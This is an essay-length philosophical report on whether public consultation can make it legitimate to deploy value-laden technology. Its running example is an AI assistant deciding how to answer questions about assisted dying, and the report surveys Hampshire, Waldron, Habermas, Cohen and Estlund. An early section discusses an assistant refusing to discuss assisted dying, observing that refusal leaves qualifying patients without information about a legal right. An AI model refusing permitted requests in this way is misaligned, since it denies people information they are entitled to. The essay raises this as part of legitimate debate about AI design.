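# Whether public consultation can make it legitimate to deploy value-laden technologies at scale

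## What public consultation, legitimacy and "the good" mean here

Public consultation means asking the public for their views before someone else makes a decision. Governments consult people about new medicines, power stations and genetically modified crops, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to consult the public about how their systems should behave. Many of these technologies are value-laden, meaning that their design or use settles questions on which people hold opposed moral views. The sponsors of a consultation often cite the answers as grounds for going ahead. Political philosophers would treat that as a claim about legitimacy and ask whether consulting people gives a company or government the right to go ahead, even against those who think the decision morally wrong.

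### An assistant and a question about dying

The rest of this report uses one example. A company runs an AI assistant that hundreds of millions of people use in many countries. Some of them ask it about assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a patient, usually a terminally ill one, to end their life. The company has to choose how the assistant responds. The assistant could decline to discuss the subject and refer the person to a helpline, give neutral information about the law and the medicine, or discuss the person's circumstances and say what seems best.

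Legislatures disagree about assisted dying, so the company cannot take a common answer from them. On 11 September 2026 the British House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill for terminally ill adults in England and Wales, though it had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying* reports that Scotland's lawmakers also rejected a bill in 2026, while those of Jersey and the Isle of Man approved theirs. In July the French National Assembly had created a right to assisted dying by 291 votes to 241, according to Echorouk Online's *La France promulgue la loi sur l'aide à mourir*. Spain has allowed euthanasia since 2021. In March 2026 India's Supreme Court for the first time let doctors withdraw life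 support under its rules on passive euthanasia, according to Hindustan Times' *Harish in India, Noelia in Spain*.

Better information would probably not end the dispute over assisted dying. In the Commons debate, a cancer surgeon told his fellow MPs that his six-month prognoses were wrong as often as right, while supporters of the bill pointed to dying people who travel to Switzerland for help that is illegal at home. Both points are true, but neither settles the dispute. Philosophers call this reasonable disagreement, meaning disagreement that remains among informed, sincere people who reason well.

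### Why no setting is neutral

A company in this position will want a setting that takes no side. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is fair, but a bland default doesn't remove it.

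*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who handles a political topic has to take some position on it. The moderate middle is a position, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Refusing to answer is the clearest example. If an assistant refuses to discuss assisted dying where it is legal, a patient who qualifies goes without information about a legal right, a harm of refusal that Fisher and colleagues mention for minorities in general. Refusal also helps keep the ban in place where assisted dying is illegal.

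Even the choice of a single word can make information less neutral. Supporters say "assisted dying", while others say "assisted suicide". Someone must also decide how much space to give disabled people's fear that a legal option would put pressure on them to use it. Stating a fact can also imply a position. Fisher and colleagues imagine a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and avoids the question by stating that the present share is 30%, which some readers will take as approval of 30%. "It is illegal in your country" can likewise be read as approval of the law. An overview of all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and an assistant that gives advice has plainly taken a stand.

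All this rules out only perfect neutrality. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and an assistant that gives a balanced overview is surely less partisan than one that urges a frightened patient one way. But choosing a degree of neutrality means trading helpfulness against safety, and fairness against the user's freedom. People who disagree about assisted dying will weigh those differently, so the company is making a contested decision whichever degree it chooses.

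### What counts as consulting the public

Public consultation, in which a company asks people for their views, is easy to confuse with voting, consent and negotiation. Each of those gives participants a power that consultation does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines its subject as a way of making collective decisions, binding on all members of a group, in which participants are in some sense equals at an essential stage. A vote can fit this description, but a consultation is by definition not binding, and its participants may not be equals either, since the sponsor decides whose answers to count and how. Consent is a person's permission for something that affects them, and withholding it should stop that thing. Ninety people who like the assistant's answers cannot consent on behalf of the ten who don't. In a negotiation, each side has something the other wants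 and can walk away, whereas a patients' group that fills in a questionnaire usually has nothing to withhold.

The main forms of consultation differ in how far the public can shape the question:

- In an open comment period the sponsor publishes a draft or a question and anyone may write in. Respondents select themselves, and they can attack the question as well as answer it.
- In a survey the sponsor, or a polling firm working for it, writes both the questions and the permitted answers. Someone who thinks that a machine should never discuss death with anybody may find no box to tick.
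- A mini-public is a randomly selected group that learns about an issue, discusses it and reports its judgement. The sponsor sets the remit, and the organisers choose the briefings and speakers, but the members typically write their recommendations in their own words. In one variant, the deliberative poll, researchers survey the group before and after discussion, usually beside a control group that does not discuss. There the researchers write the questions again.

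In every case, someone other than the participants makes the decision afterwards. France held a mini-public on this subject at President Emmanuel Macron's request, and in 2023 its 184 members, drawn by lot, favoured changing the law. Parliament then debated the text for years before the Assembly made the final decision. Uptake is the extent to which a consultation changes the decision that prompted it. The convention's uptake looks high because the law moved in the direction its members wanted, but they had no vote on the text, and the sequence of events alone cannot show that Parliament would have acted differently without them. A company that consulted the public on its assistant would be in a simpler and less comfortable position, because it would both ask the question and decide what to do with the answer.

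### Legitimacy, approval and justice

Normative legitimacy is the right to make and impose a decision. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was rightly made. Researchers can measure this belief, and it can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the study of perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that authority rested on the belief of those who obeyed it.

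The French assisted-dying law shows the difference between public acceptance of a law and the right to pass it. Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron* reports that Macron greeted the Constitutional Council's approval of the law as the completion of an exemplary democratic debate, while the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, an opponent, said it was indignant at the ruling. A poll could find out which reaction more people share, but it would not establish whether Parliament had the right to pass the law.

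Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on technology often mistake public acceptance for legitimacy. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the public to misjudge legitimacy more often with automated decision systems, which is software that wholly or partly automates decisions about people, such as who gets bail or a university place. They give three reasons: people stop questioning what they use every day, software looks objective, and firms keep its workings secret. They don't dismiss public belief altogether, because firms need it to keep operating and campaigners can use that need to put pressure on them.

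Stone and Mittelstadt's corporate examples are not enough to make the case against consultation in particular. The public was wrong about Enron because it lacked the facts, and a mini-public is meant to supply them. It is harder to say whether an informed group that approves of a decision can still be wrong about its legitimacy, because that depends on what legitimacy requires.

Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that accuracy, fairness, efficiency and expertise don't make power legitimate. They borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may exercise power, how they should exercise it, and for what ends. Even if you would manage a friend's money far better than your friend does, you have no right to manage it. Similarly, a panel of the best medical ethicists might write excellent answers on assisted dying without showing that the company had the right to impose them. Not everyone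 accepts this. On Raz's account, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act better on the reasons that already apply to them, so competence counts directly towards legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt side with philosophers who think that people who are ruled very well can still object that nobody authorised their rulers.

Legitimacy also differs from justice, though philosophers disagree about how much. John Rawls held that political institutions can be legitimate but unjust, but that just ones are always legitimate. Philip Pettit holds that either can exist without the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On his view, a state is just if the order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. By analogy, the company could give the right answer about assisted dying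 and still lack the legitimacy to give it.

### Procedure and substance, twice over

The word "procedural" causes confusion here because it belongs to two separate contrasts.

A substantive conception of the good is a view of what makes a life or a society go well, independent of how anyone decides. The Catholic archbishop Richard Moth, who called the British bill "wrong in principle", evidently holds one, as does a campaigner who thinks that a good death is one the patient controls. On a procedural conception, the good for a group is whatever the group chooses through a suitable process.

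The other contrast is between procedural and substantive standards of legitimacy. A decision meets a procedural standard if the right people made it in the right way. A substantive standard also requires the decision's content to pass some test, such as respecting basic rights.

A position in one contrast doesn't determine a position in the other. Someone who agrees with the archbishop may still accept that Parliament has the right to decide, combining a substantive view of the good with a procedural standard of legitimacy, or may think that no vote could authorise killing. Someone else may believe that a society's good is simply what it chooses, and still hold that no choice is legitimate if it strips disabled people of equal protection. Inferring that any consultation result is legitimate because people disagree about the good therefore requires a further premise about legitimacy, and that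 premise is what is in dispute.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure certain to reach it. For example, when two people share a cake, one cuts and the other chooses, so the cutter, who gets what is left, cuts as evenly as possible. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no certain procedure. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, but even a flawless trial can convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If gamblers freely make a fair bet and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of the money is just because they actually followed the procedure.

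The Commons votes show why the difference matters. If there is a truth about whether the law should permit assisted dying, Parliament resembles the trial court, and at least one of its two votes on nearly the same bill was wrong, unless something relevant changed in between. If Parliament resembles the betting table, both votes were right. Newey (2012) finds none of Rawls's three kinds satisfactory as an account of procedural justice, objecting, for instance, that the imperfect kind assumes an authoritative source of justice outside procedures. People who think assisted dying is wrong in principle already assume there is such a source, so this objection is unlikely to persuade them.

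Gambling is a poor analogy for consultation because gamblers must accept the result of a bet, while a sponsor can hear the public's views and then decide whether to follow them. Even a fair consultation therefore does not make the sponsor's decision fair unless something ties that decision to what the public said.

### Whether a private company needs legitimacy

Theories of legitimacy were developed for states, which tax and imprison people who never agreed to either, whereas nobody has to use the assistant. A company can also argue that it has free speech rights, which Fisher and colleagues give as one reason not to demand neutrality from it, and that it already operates under laws passed by elected legislatures. On accounts like Rawls's, legitimacy is about justifying coercion, so a firm that only answers questions may have nothing to justify. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly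 argues that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because it either works inside systems that are already coercive or does not make coercion more pervasive.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that coercion is the wrong test. They define power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests, and they think it needs a new justification whenever the parties to the relationship or the kind of power changes. They concede that an insurer that sets premiums with new software may already have all the authority it needs. Their clearest example of a case that does need new justification is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants for American courts. Its maker gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

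The case for requiring legitimacy is weaker for the assistant than for COMPAS. An answer about assisted dying is not a decision about the person who asked, who can ignore it or see a doctor. But choice protects users only if they have real alternatives, and they have few if every large provider adopts the same setting. Nor does it protect people who never use the assistant. A disabled man who fears that easy advice on assisted dying will change what his relatives expect of him has a stake in the setting but cannot opt out of its effects. So the company's need for legitimacy seems real but slight when the assistant is one product among many, and much greater when people depend on it and non-users bear the consequences.

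If the company does need legitimacy, the theories built for states transfer badly. Consent must be informed and voluntary, but Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems are often too opaque for consent to be informed and too hard to avoid for it to be voluntary, especially for poor people. They think consent works at best where the stakes are low. Rawls's idea of public reason is that power needs a justification no reasonable person would reject. He meant it for constitutional fundamentals, and it can't settle details such as how many people a bail tool may wrongly detain to avoid wrongly releasing others. Freedom and the protection of the vulnerable both qualify as public reasons, but they don't settle whether the company's assistant should refuse. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups that already share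 many beliefs.

They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which each person has equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Legislatures would set the limits and leave technical choices to experts, as they do when they license insurers without fixing each premium. Even an unequal democracy would confer some legitimacy. This proposal depends on contestability, the power of affected people to challenge a decision and have it revised or reversed, and holding a consultation does not by itself give them that power. The proposal also suits a bail tool used in one country better than an assistant used in both London and Paris, where the two legislatures reached opposite results within two months.

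### Where the views part

The main disagreements are about what else, if anything, legitimacy requires besides consultation. Stuart Hampshire thought that people with opposed moralities could share little more than a commitment to hear both sides fairly. Is that enough? Can discussion bring them to a common view, or at least to meta-agreement, where they agree on the options and the dimensions of the dispute but not on the answer? Do they need an overlapping consensus, a set of shared principles that each party supports for its own moral reasons? Can a decision be illegitimate simply because it is wrong, however many people approved it? Can consulting people ever replace their consent, the law, or the power to object? And which people should a company have consulted about an assistant used in several countries?

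## The view that a fair hearing is enough

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that people with opposed moralities need to hear each other through an institution they both recognise, but need not agree about what is good. He wrote about justice rather than legitimacy. But he held that people who lose after a fair procedure should normally accept the result, which comes close to saying that a fair procedure gives the right to decide.

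Abramovich (2019), in *Conflict or Avoiding Evil*, traces this view partly to the Second World War, when Hampshire, as an intelligence officer, interrogated senior SS officials. He came away convinced that people are as capable of evil as of good. He thought any morality might turn out to be evil, so he wanted rules to stop any single morality from dominating the rest.

### Why Hampshire expected no agreement

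Hampshire's (1996) lectures, *Justice Is Conflict*, start from Plato's comparison of a just city to a just mind. Plato thought that reason brings harmony to both. Hampshire keeps the comparison but denies that either will ever be harmonious.

He based this on an account of where conceptions of the good come from. People prove theorems and weigh evidence in much the same way everywhere, but imagination leads them to different ideas of a good life. Those ideas develop from their attachments to the particular people, places, languages and rituals they grew up with.

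Edyvane (2019), in *‘Richly Imaginative Barbarism’*, explains that philosophers who believe in many conflicting values usually think the values come first and cause the conflict, whereas Hampshire thought the conflict comes first. In his view, people define themselves by what they reject, as some early monks did when they turned against the splendour of the Church, and new values come out of the rejection. Understanding each other better would therefore not end moral conflict on this account, because any settled way of life would sooner or later provoke someone to reject it.

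Hampshire also dismissed the old hope that science and industry would gradually make everyone liberal. He was a liberal himself and expected much of humanity to find him superficial. He thought liberals might agree on Rawls's principles of justice, but that this avoided the harder problem of how to live with people who regard tolerance as evil.

Hampshire admitted that part of this is speculation, but his argument depends only on the claim that some disagreements last longer than the time available for a decision. The dispute over assisted dying plainly has.

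### From conflict to a hearing

People who disagree still have to make decisions together. Hampshire thought that almost any society needs a court or something like it to judge between rival claims, a council to choose policies such as war or peace, and some form of inquiry to find out who was responsible for a disaster. The rules of these bodies vary enormously, but fair bodies all hear both sides before they decide, a principle lawyers call *audi alteram partem*, or "hear the other side". Hampshire held that a procedure that violates this principle is unjust everywhere, whatever anyone's conception of the good.

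He added that a just procedure needs an institution, such as a parliament, court or assembly, with its own recognised rules. Reason doesn't determine what those rules should be. They are mostly left over from old compromises, and people respect them largely because they are familiar.

Familiarity is a weak basis for a rule's authority. According to Times Higher Education's *Just when you thought democratic socialism was buried, a theory of justice*, a review of Hampshire's later book of the same name, the rules of justice must be shown to deserve their authority and not just be products of chance and power. Hampshire's partial answer is that people can argue about the rules too, as long as they hear both sides. That helps people who already have a place in the institution, but anyone the rules exclude would first need a hearing on whether they should be included.

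Hampshire expected to be on the losing side often. He thought people could detest a result and still respect the process, and that he and his allies should "sadly follow the democratic rules", expecting their opponents to do the same. The House of Commons votes on assisted dying fit this view well. Supporters won in 2025 and lost in 2026, so each side has had to live with a defeat.

Hampshire allowed people to override fair procedure in exceptional circumstances to protect another essential value. His two examples were "the avoidance of widespread misery or the preservation of life". Supporters of assisted dying appeal to something like the first and opponents to the second. The wording of an assistant's answers is hardly an exceptional circumstance, but people will feel least bound by a fair hearing when they think lives depend on the result, as many do with assisted dying.

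### An equal say is more than a hearing

The parties to a lawsuit get a hearing, but they don't vote on the verdict. Hampshire even counted a monarch's council of advisers among the bodies that can hear both sides. Other philosophers think people who disagree are owed a share in the decision.

Jeremy Waldron holds this view, and the philosopher David Estlund divides his position into two claims. The first is that reasonable people can disagree about everything, including what fairness and legitimacy require. The second is that a decision can have authority because it came from discussion and majority voting that were fair to all citizens and points of view. The link between them is the idea that, when there is no agreed answer to point to, giving some people's judgement extra weight treats the others as inferior.

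Thomas Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, bases a similar conclusion on public equality, the principle that institutions should treat people as equals in ways those people can see. A democratic assembly does this by giving each person an equal say. Christiano thinks the same principle supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, so it also limits the majority's authority.

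People can get an equal hearing without having any say in the decision. Suppose a company that runs an AI assistant consults 100 people. Sixty want it to discuss users' circumstances when they ask about assisted dying, and forty want it to give only neutral information. The company listens to each person for ten minutes, then makes the assistant refuse the subject altogether, which neither group wanted.

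People can have an equal say without majority rule. Each of the 100 could mark a ballot, and the company could draw one at random and follow it. Everyone would have the same chance of deciding, and the minority would get its way 40% of the time. Anyone who prefers majority voting to this lottery needs a reason besides equality.

Hampshire saw no special value in majorities. He thought that a wrong policy is no less wrong for being popular, and that democratic constitutions are valuable because they protect minorities and ensure they are heard. The forty might well prefer his view to Waldron's. But if a hearing is all anyone gets, both the forty and the sixty depend on the goodwill of whoever is listening.

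Estlund thinks that Waldron's two claims clash with the liberal idea that power must be justifiable to everyone who is reasonable. If reasonable people can disagree about everything, they can disagree about whether majority voting is fair, and then it isn't justifiable to all of them. Waldron would have to give something up, and the easiest thing to drop is probably the demand for justification to everyone, since people need some common decision even when no procedure suits them all. Some people would then have to live under a procedure they reasonably reject. The same is true of Hampshire's view, because people can reasonably disagree about what a fair hearing involves.

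### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund is also known for a simpler objection to resting legitimacy on fairness alone. Tossing a coin is as fair as any way of choosing between two options. If only fairness mattered, the Commons could have decided the assisted dying bill by coin toss, without debate. Hardly anyone would accept that, so people must want more than fairness from a procedure. Estlund suggests that a good procedure also does better than chance at finding the right answer.

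Defenders of voting can reply without assuming that there is a right answer to find. A vote tends to select what most people think best, whereas a coin flip ignores what anyone thinks. People can care about that difference without believing that majorities are wise. The coin-flip objection also applies less easily to Christiano's theory than to a bare appeal to fairness. Estlund himself calls the approach promising because it neither ignores outcomes nor treats them as all that matters.

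Hampshire would reply that a coin toss gives nobody a hearing. That reply works against a bare coin toss, but not if the Commons held its full debate and then tossed the coin. Both sides would have had a hearing, but a pointless one, because nothing they said could have affected the result. Hampshire therefore needs the decision to depend on the arguments, and he seems to have assumed that it would. In *Innocence and Experience*, an earlier book that Abramovich quotes, he wrote that a decision is completely fair only if someone has impartially weighed the main considerations. His example of a duel fits this badly. He said that a duel, unlike an ambush, can be fair because both duellists have an equal opportunity under known rules, but the result of a duel doesn't depend on arguments. He did concede that the analogy was only partial.

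A decision-maker needs some standard for weighing arguments. A Catholic archbishop and a right-to-die campaigner would give very different weight to the same patient's wish to die. So even though a hearing can be neutral between conceptions of the good, the decision that follows can't be. Hampshire could accept this, since he never promised neutral outcomes. He can assure the losing side that someone took its case seriously, which would not be true of a coin toss, but many losers will want more than that.

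### Whether fair procedure is itself a contested value

Hampshire said that people will never agree on a substantive account of justice but can agree on fair procedures. Critics have called this incoherent because fairness is a value too, and it is unclear why people would agree about it when they disagree about all the others.

Joshua Cohen makes a more careful version of this criticism in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), a response to Hampshire's earlier writings. He argues that agreement on procedure can't be separated from agreement on substance. He imagines a country with several religions where everyone accepts democratic procedures and has full political rights. The majority then passes a constitutional amendment that makes everyone worship on Sunday. The minority can still speak, vote and campaign for repeal, so the procedure remains intact. But people who believe God requires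 them to worship on another day could hardly have agreed to a procedure that might produce this result. They would accept the procedure only if it protected their religion, and that protection is a matter of substance.

Cohen makes the same point about the reasons for wanting a hearing, which also apply outside politics. One reason is that people have convictions they feel bound to express, and another is that an equal place in politics publicly recognizes their worth. A conviction that obliges someone to speak about a law may also oblige them to live in a certain way, so anyone who accepts it as a reason for a hearing has some reason to accept freedom of conscience as well.

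He concludes only that if people with opposed moralities can agree on democratic procedures, they can also agree on some substantive principles. He doesn't claim to have shown that they can agree on either, and a sceptic could use the same argument to conclude that they will agree on neither.

Cohen also complains that Hampshire never explains what makes a procedure fair. Hampshire thought that some practices, such as slavery, are unjust in all circumstances. But if unrestricted majority rule counts as fair, a majority could vote for slavery. Cohen assumes that Hampshire had in mind a procedure in which people give reasons, and that slavery fails because nobody can give an adequate reason for it.

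In the 1996 lectures, Hampshire asked what authority fair procedure could have for someone whose conception of the good has no place for it. He answered that its authority comes from practical reasoning itself, because everyone weighs pros and cons when making up their own mind. He thought that people learn to do this by watching public arguments, starting with those in their own families, and then repeating the pattern silently. Someone who refuses to hear the other side in public is therefore refusing to do what they already do when they make a decision alone.

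Edyvane's account of the two kinds of thinking shows why this is at least coherent. Hampshire put most values on the side of imagination, where people diverge, but he put fair hearing on the side of reason, where they converge, so it doesn't compete with conceptions of the good. Hampshire also said that his argument was general and that democracy by ballot box was only one kind of government. Cohen's examples mostly start from people who already accept democracy, so they count less against the bare requirement to hear the other side. But that requirement leaves a great deal open, including who counts as a side and who judges.

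*'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* argues that Hampshire's foundations are neither universal nor strong enough to bind anyone, and proposes to replace them with an idea of procedural equality that everyone in a conflict of values could endorse. Hampshire's reasoning does seem to have a gap. Even if I have to consider the arguments against my view, it doesn't follow that I have to let other people make them, since a dictator can weigh the pros and cons alone.

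Abramovich finds a different justification in Hampshire's work: fair procedure protects everyone from domination. People who disagree about the good still agree that tyranny, torture and starvation are evils, and anyone who might lose has reason to want rules that restrain the winner. I find this more convincing than the argument from practical reason, but it works best among rivals of roughly equal strength. A company that sets the rules for hundreds of millions of users has little reason to fear that they will dominate it.

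### What a fair hearing would require of the company

In the assistant example, the company would have to let the opposed sides put their own cases. These sides include people who think that helping someone die is always wrong, patients who want that help, disabled people who fear pressure to accept it, and people who think that a machine should never discuss the subject. They could put their cases in open comments but not in a survey with fixed answers. A mini-public that questions speakers from each side probably comes closest to the kind of argument Hampshire had in mind.

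If the company did all this and then decided alone, it would not automatically fail Hampshire's test, since judges decide alone too. But the hearing has to be able to affect the decision. Cohen argues that people have not really had a hearing if something bars their views from influencing the result. If the company has already chosen the setting and built its product around it, the consultation is like the Commons debate followed by a coin toss, because what people say does not affect the result.

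The company may have listened fairly even if it adopted few of the recommendations, because some may have been poorly supported. A published, reasoned response to the losing side's best arguments would be better evidence of a real hearing than the number of recommendations adopted.

Impartiality is harder for the company because it makes money when people use the assistant and has to worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. Lawyers pair the rule about hearing the other side with the rule that nobody should judge their own case, and a company that decides on its own product breaks the second. The company could hand the decision to an independent panel, but if the panel's ruling were binding, this would no longer be a consultation.

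The company also lacks the kind of institution that Hampshire thought necessary, because it invents the procedure itself and can change or abandon it afterwards. Hampshire thought that new institutions could earn respect through use, though, and he hoped that repeated disarmament negotiations would build up a kind of case law. A company could attempt something similar by consulting at fixed intervals, under published rules, and explaining any departure from its earlier decisions. A single consultation before a launch can't earn respect in this way, and it doesn't give the losers a realistic chance of winning next time, which Hampshire expected democratic politics to provide.

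A government agency may be a closer comparison than a court or parliament, since its officials, like the company, consult people and then decide. *Justice, Conflict, and Adversary Argument* (2014) applies Hampshire's ideas to American public administration and defends settling disputes about interests and values by adversarial argument rather than force. But a legislature gives an agency its task and can take it away, whereas the company gave itself the task of deciding how its assistant talks about dying.

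The company fails Waldron's and Christiano's standard of an equal say, however carefully it listens. It could reply that citizens are owed an equal say in making laws, but customers are not owed one in a firm's decisions, and that a legislature has already decided who chooses the setting if it leaves the choice to the company. That reply might work within one country. But the company's right to decide would then come from the legislature's permission, so it would have the same right if it had consulted nobody.

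## The view that reasoned discussion can lead to a shared view

Hampshire expected opponents to hear each other and then go on disagreeing, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought that people who argue under the right conditions can come to agree on the rules that bind them all. If everyone with a stake in an AI assistant agreed in this way on how it should handle questions about assisted dying, nobody would have to live with a rule that someone else had imposed.

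In his early work, Habermas criticized a view he called decisionism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, decisionists think politics is a clash of subjective values that no argument can change, so leaders can only choose between those values or add them up. A company that surveys its users and adopts the most popular setting is adding up what people wanted before anyone gave them a reason to want something else.

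### The discourse principle

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, tests norms, or general rules of conduct, with his discourse principle, (D). Under (D), a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, an argument in which people try to convince each other about what to do. His principle of universalisation, (U), specifies that a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences, for each person's interests and values, of everyone following it.

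Suppose the norm is that assistants should give neutral information about assisted dying to any adult who asks. Under (U), approval from most users isn't enough. The norm also affects a disabled man who never uses the assistant but fears what his relatives will come to expect of him. The others have to consider the norm from his position, and he has to consider it from that of a patient looking for information about a legal right.

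Agreement counts only if the discussion meets four conditions:

- It is open to everyone who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
- The participants mean what they say.
- They are free from outside and inner coercion, so that only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.

Habermas thought that people commit themselves to these conditions just by arguing in earnest. If a company announced that it had convinced the whole room after sending the objectors home, it would undermine its own claim, because convincing people means answering their objections. Habermas tried to derive (U) from these conditions and a general idea of what it means to justify a norm.

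According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas's critics and nearly all his followers reject the derivation. Seyla Benhabib argued that the theory needs openly moral premises about respecting everyone and treating others as equals. If she is right, someone who thinks a religious authority should settle the matter is rejecting a moral premise, rather than contradicting himself as Habermas's argument requires.

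In practice, no discussion can include everyone concerned. Although (D) is about what people could accept, Habermas held that they have to actually talk, so a company can't work out the answer in a meeting of its own staff. He thought Kant had made a similar mistake by expecting each person to imagine everyone else's position alone, which works only if people's lives and interests are fairly alike. The conclusions of an actual discussion can still be wrong, so if all 100 members of a mini-public agree, that is some evidence of what everyone could accept, but far from proof.

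### Why Habermas doesn't promise a shared good

Habermas separates moral questions from ethical ones. Moral questions are about what is equally in everyone's interest, and a good answer should be able to win everyone's agreement. Ethical questions are about what a good life is for a particular person or community. The answers depend on the history and identity of that person or community, so outsiders don't have to share them.

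Habermas describes people in a modern society who have lost their common moral background and want to settle their conflicts by talking. They first try to work out a shared understanding of the good life. He calls this attempt "doomed to failure", because the more carefully people examine their deepest values, the more clearly they see that these values compete. All they still share is the practice of arguing, which he admits is a meagre basis. He hopes it will be enough for agreement on norms such as human rights, but he does not expect it to produce a shared conception of the good.

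In the assistant example, the question of whether a good death is one the patient controls would be ethical, and people could go on disagreeing about it. The question of whether an assistant may push a frightened person towards death would be moral, and almost everyone could probably agree that it may not. The choice between refusing, informing and advising is harder to classify.

The parties may not accept Habermas's classification either. When Archbishop Moth called the British bill wrong in principle, he meant that it was wrong for everyone, not only for Catholics. But a universal ban on assisted dying fails Habermas's test if right-to-die campaigners could never accept it, and a universal right to assisted dying fails if the archbishop could never accept that. The question then seems to become an ethical one that people answer for themselves, which is close to what the campaigners wanted.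 Habermas could reply that the two sides might agree if they argued for long enough under ideal conditions, and he may be right, but the company has to choose a setting now.

### Cohen's ideal procedure

(D) tests whether a norm is valid, but a company also needs to know whether it can legitimately impose one. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Joshua Cohen (1989) describes an ideal procedure for making decisions together and treats a result as legitimate if equals could agree to it through free and reasoned discussion.

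The participants in this procedure are free, in that no earlier authority limits what they may decide beyond the requirements of deliberation itself. They must give reasons for their proposals, which are accepted or rejected on those reasons alone. They are equals, so anyone can add to the agenda, and wealth and power give nobody a better chance of being heard. They also aim at consensus, so they look for reasons that can persuade everyone else committed to the process. Cohen doesn't guarantee that they will find any. If they don't, they vote, but by then each has had to look for arguments the others could accept.

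Cohen later acknowledged that this ideal assumes away inequalities of power. In remarks published in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he says gross inequalities undermine any confidence that reasoning will decide the result. He also doubts that people will accept the discipline of reasoning together if they can easily walk away. For example, a firm that can move its investments elsewhere at almost no cost has little reason to deliberate seriously with workers about labour standards.

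An AI company that consults the public can walk away even more easily, since it only has to ignore the participants' report. On Cohen's account, it would have to give up some of this freedom before its consultation could count as reasoning together. Paying participants and training moderators could make the discussion more equal, but neither would reduce the company's power over what happens after the discussion.

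### What counts as rational persuasion

Rational persuasion happens when someone changes their mind because they have understood the reasons offered and judged them good. People can also come to agree for other reasons. A woman might join the company's mini-public thinking that the assistant should refuse to discuss assisted dying, and leave thinking that it should give neutral information about it.

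She may have been rationally persuaded, if a nurse convinced her that people who get no answer turn to worse sources. She may have conformed, going along with the others because she noticed she was the only one at her table who disagreed. She may have bargained, still thinking refusal is best but giving way because the others agreed to put a helpline number at the top of every answer. Or the organisers may have manipulated her by leaving something out of the briefing because they knew it would have kept her from changing her mind. Manipulation of this kind works only while she doesn't know about it.

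Habermas distinguishes persuasion from bargaining. People who reach an agreement in his sense have been convinced, while parties to a contract each accept it because it serves their own purposes. He also describes speakers who let others believe they are trying to reach an understanding when they really want a particular result. A company that had already chosen its setting and consulted the public to win approval would be doing this, even if the participants were sincere with each other.

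A lasting, sincere change of mind doesn't always come from good reasons. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people's moral views are likely to converge. In 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely, but argument alone didn't produce that change.

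Moving towards the majority can be rational, though. If nine thoughtful people at the woman's table disagree with her, she may have missed something. How much weight she should give their disagreement depends on whether they reached their views separately and whether the question has a right answer.

### Discussion as a way of finding the right answer

David Estlund's coin-flip objection was that people want more than fairness from a procedure. In his own theory, epistemic proceduralism, he tries to explain what else they want. On this theory, a decision is legitimate, even if it is wrong, when it comes from a procedure that does better than chance at finding the right answer and that people can accept from every reasonable point of view. Similarly, a prison officer should normally carry out a sentence even if he suspects the jury was wrong, because jury trials are a reliable way of deciding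 such cases. Estlund doesn't give moral experts the power to decide, because reasonable people disagree about who those experts are.

Why would ordinary people do better than chance? The best-known answer is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 1,001 people vote on two options, one of which is correct, and each person independently has a probability *p* of choosing it. The probability that the majority is correct is the sum, for every *k* from 501 to 1,001, of

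C(1001, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1001 − *k*)

where C(1001, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 1,001. If *p* is 0.55, about 551 people will vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if that number falls to 500 or below, which is more than three standard deviations under the average. So the majority is correct about 99.9% of the time. If *p* is 0.45, it is correct about 0.1% of the time. For a mini-public of 101 people, the figures are about 84% and 16%.

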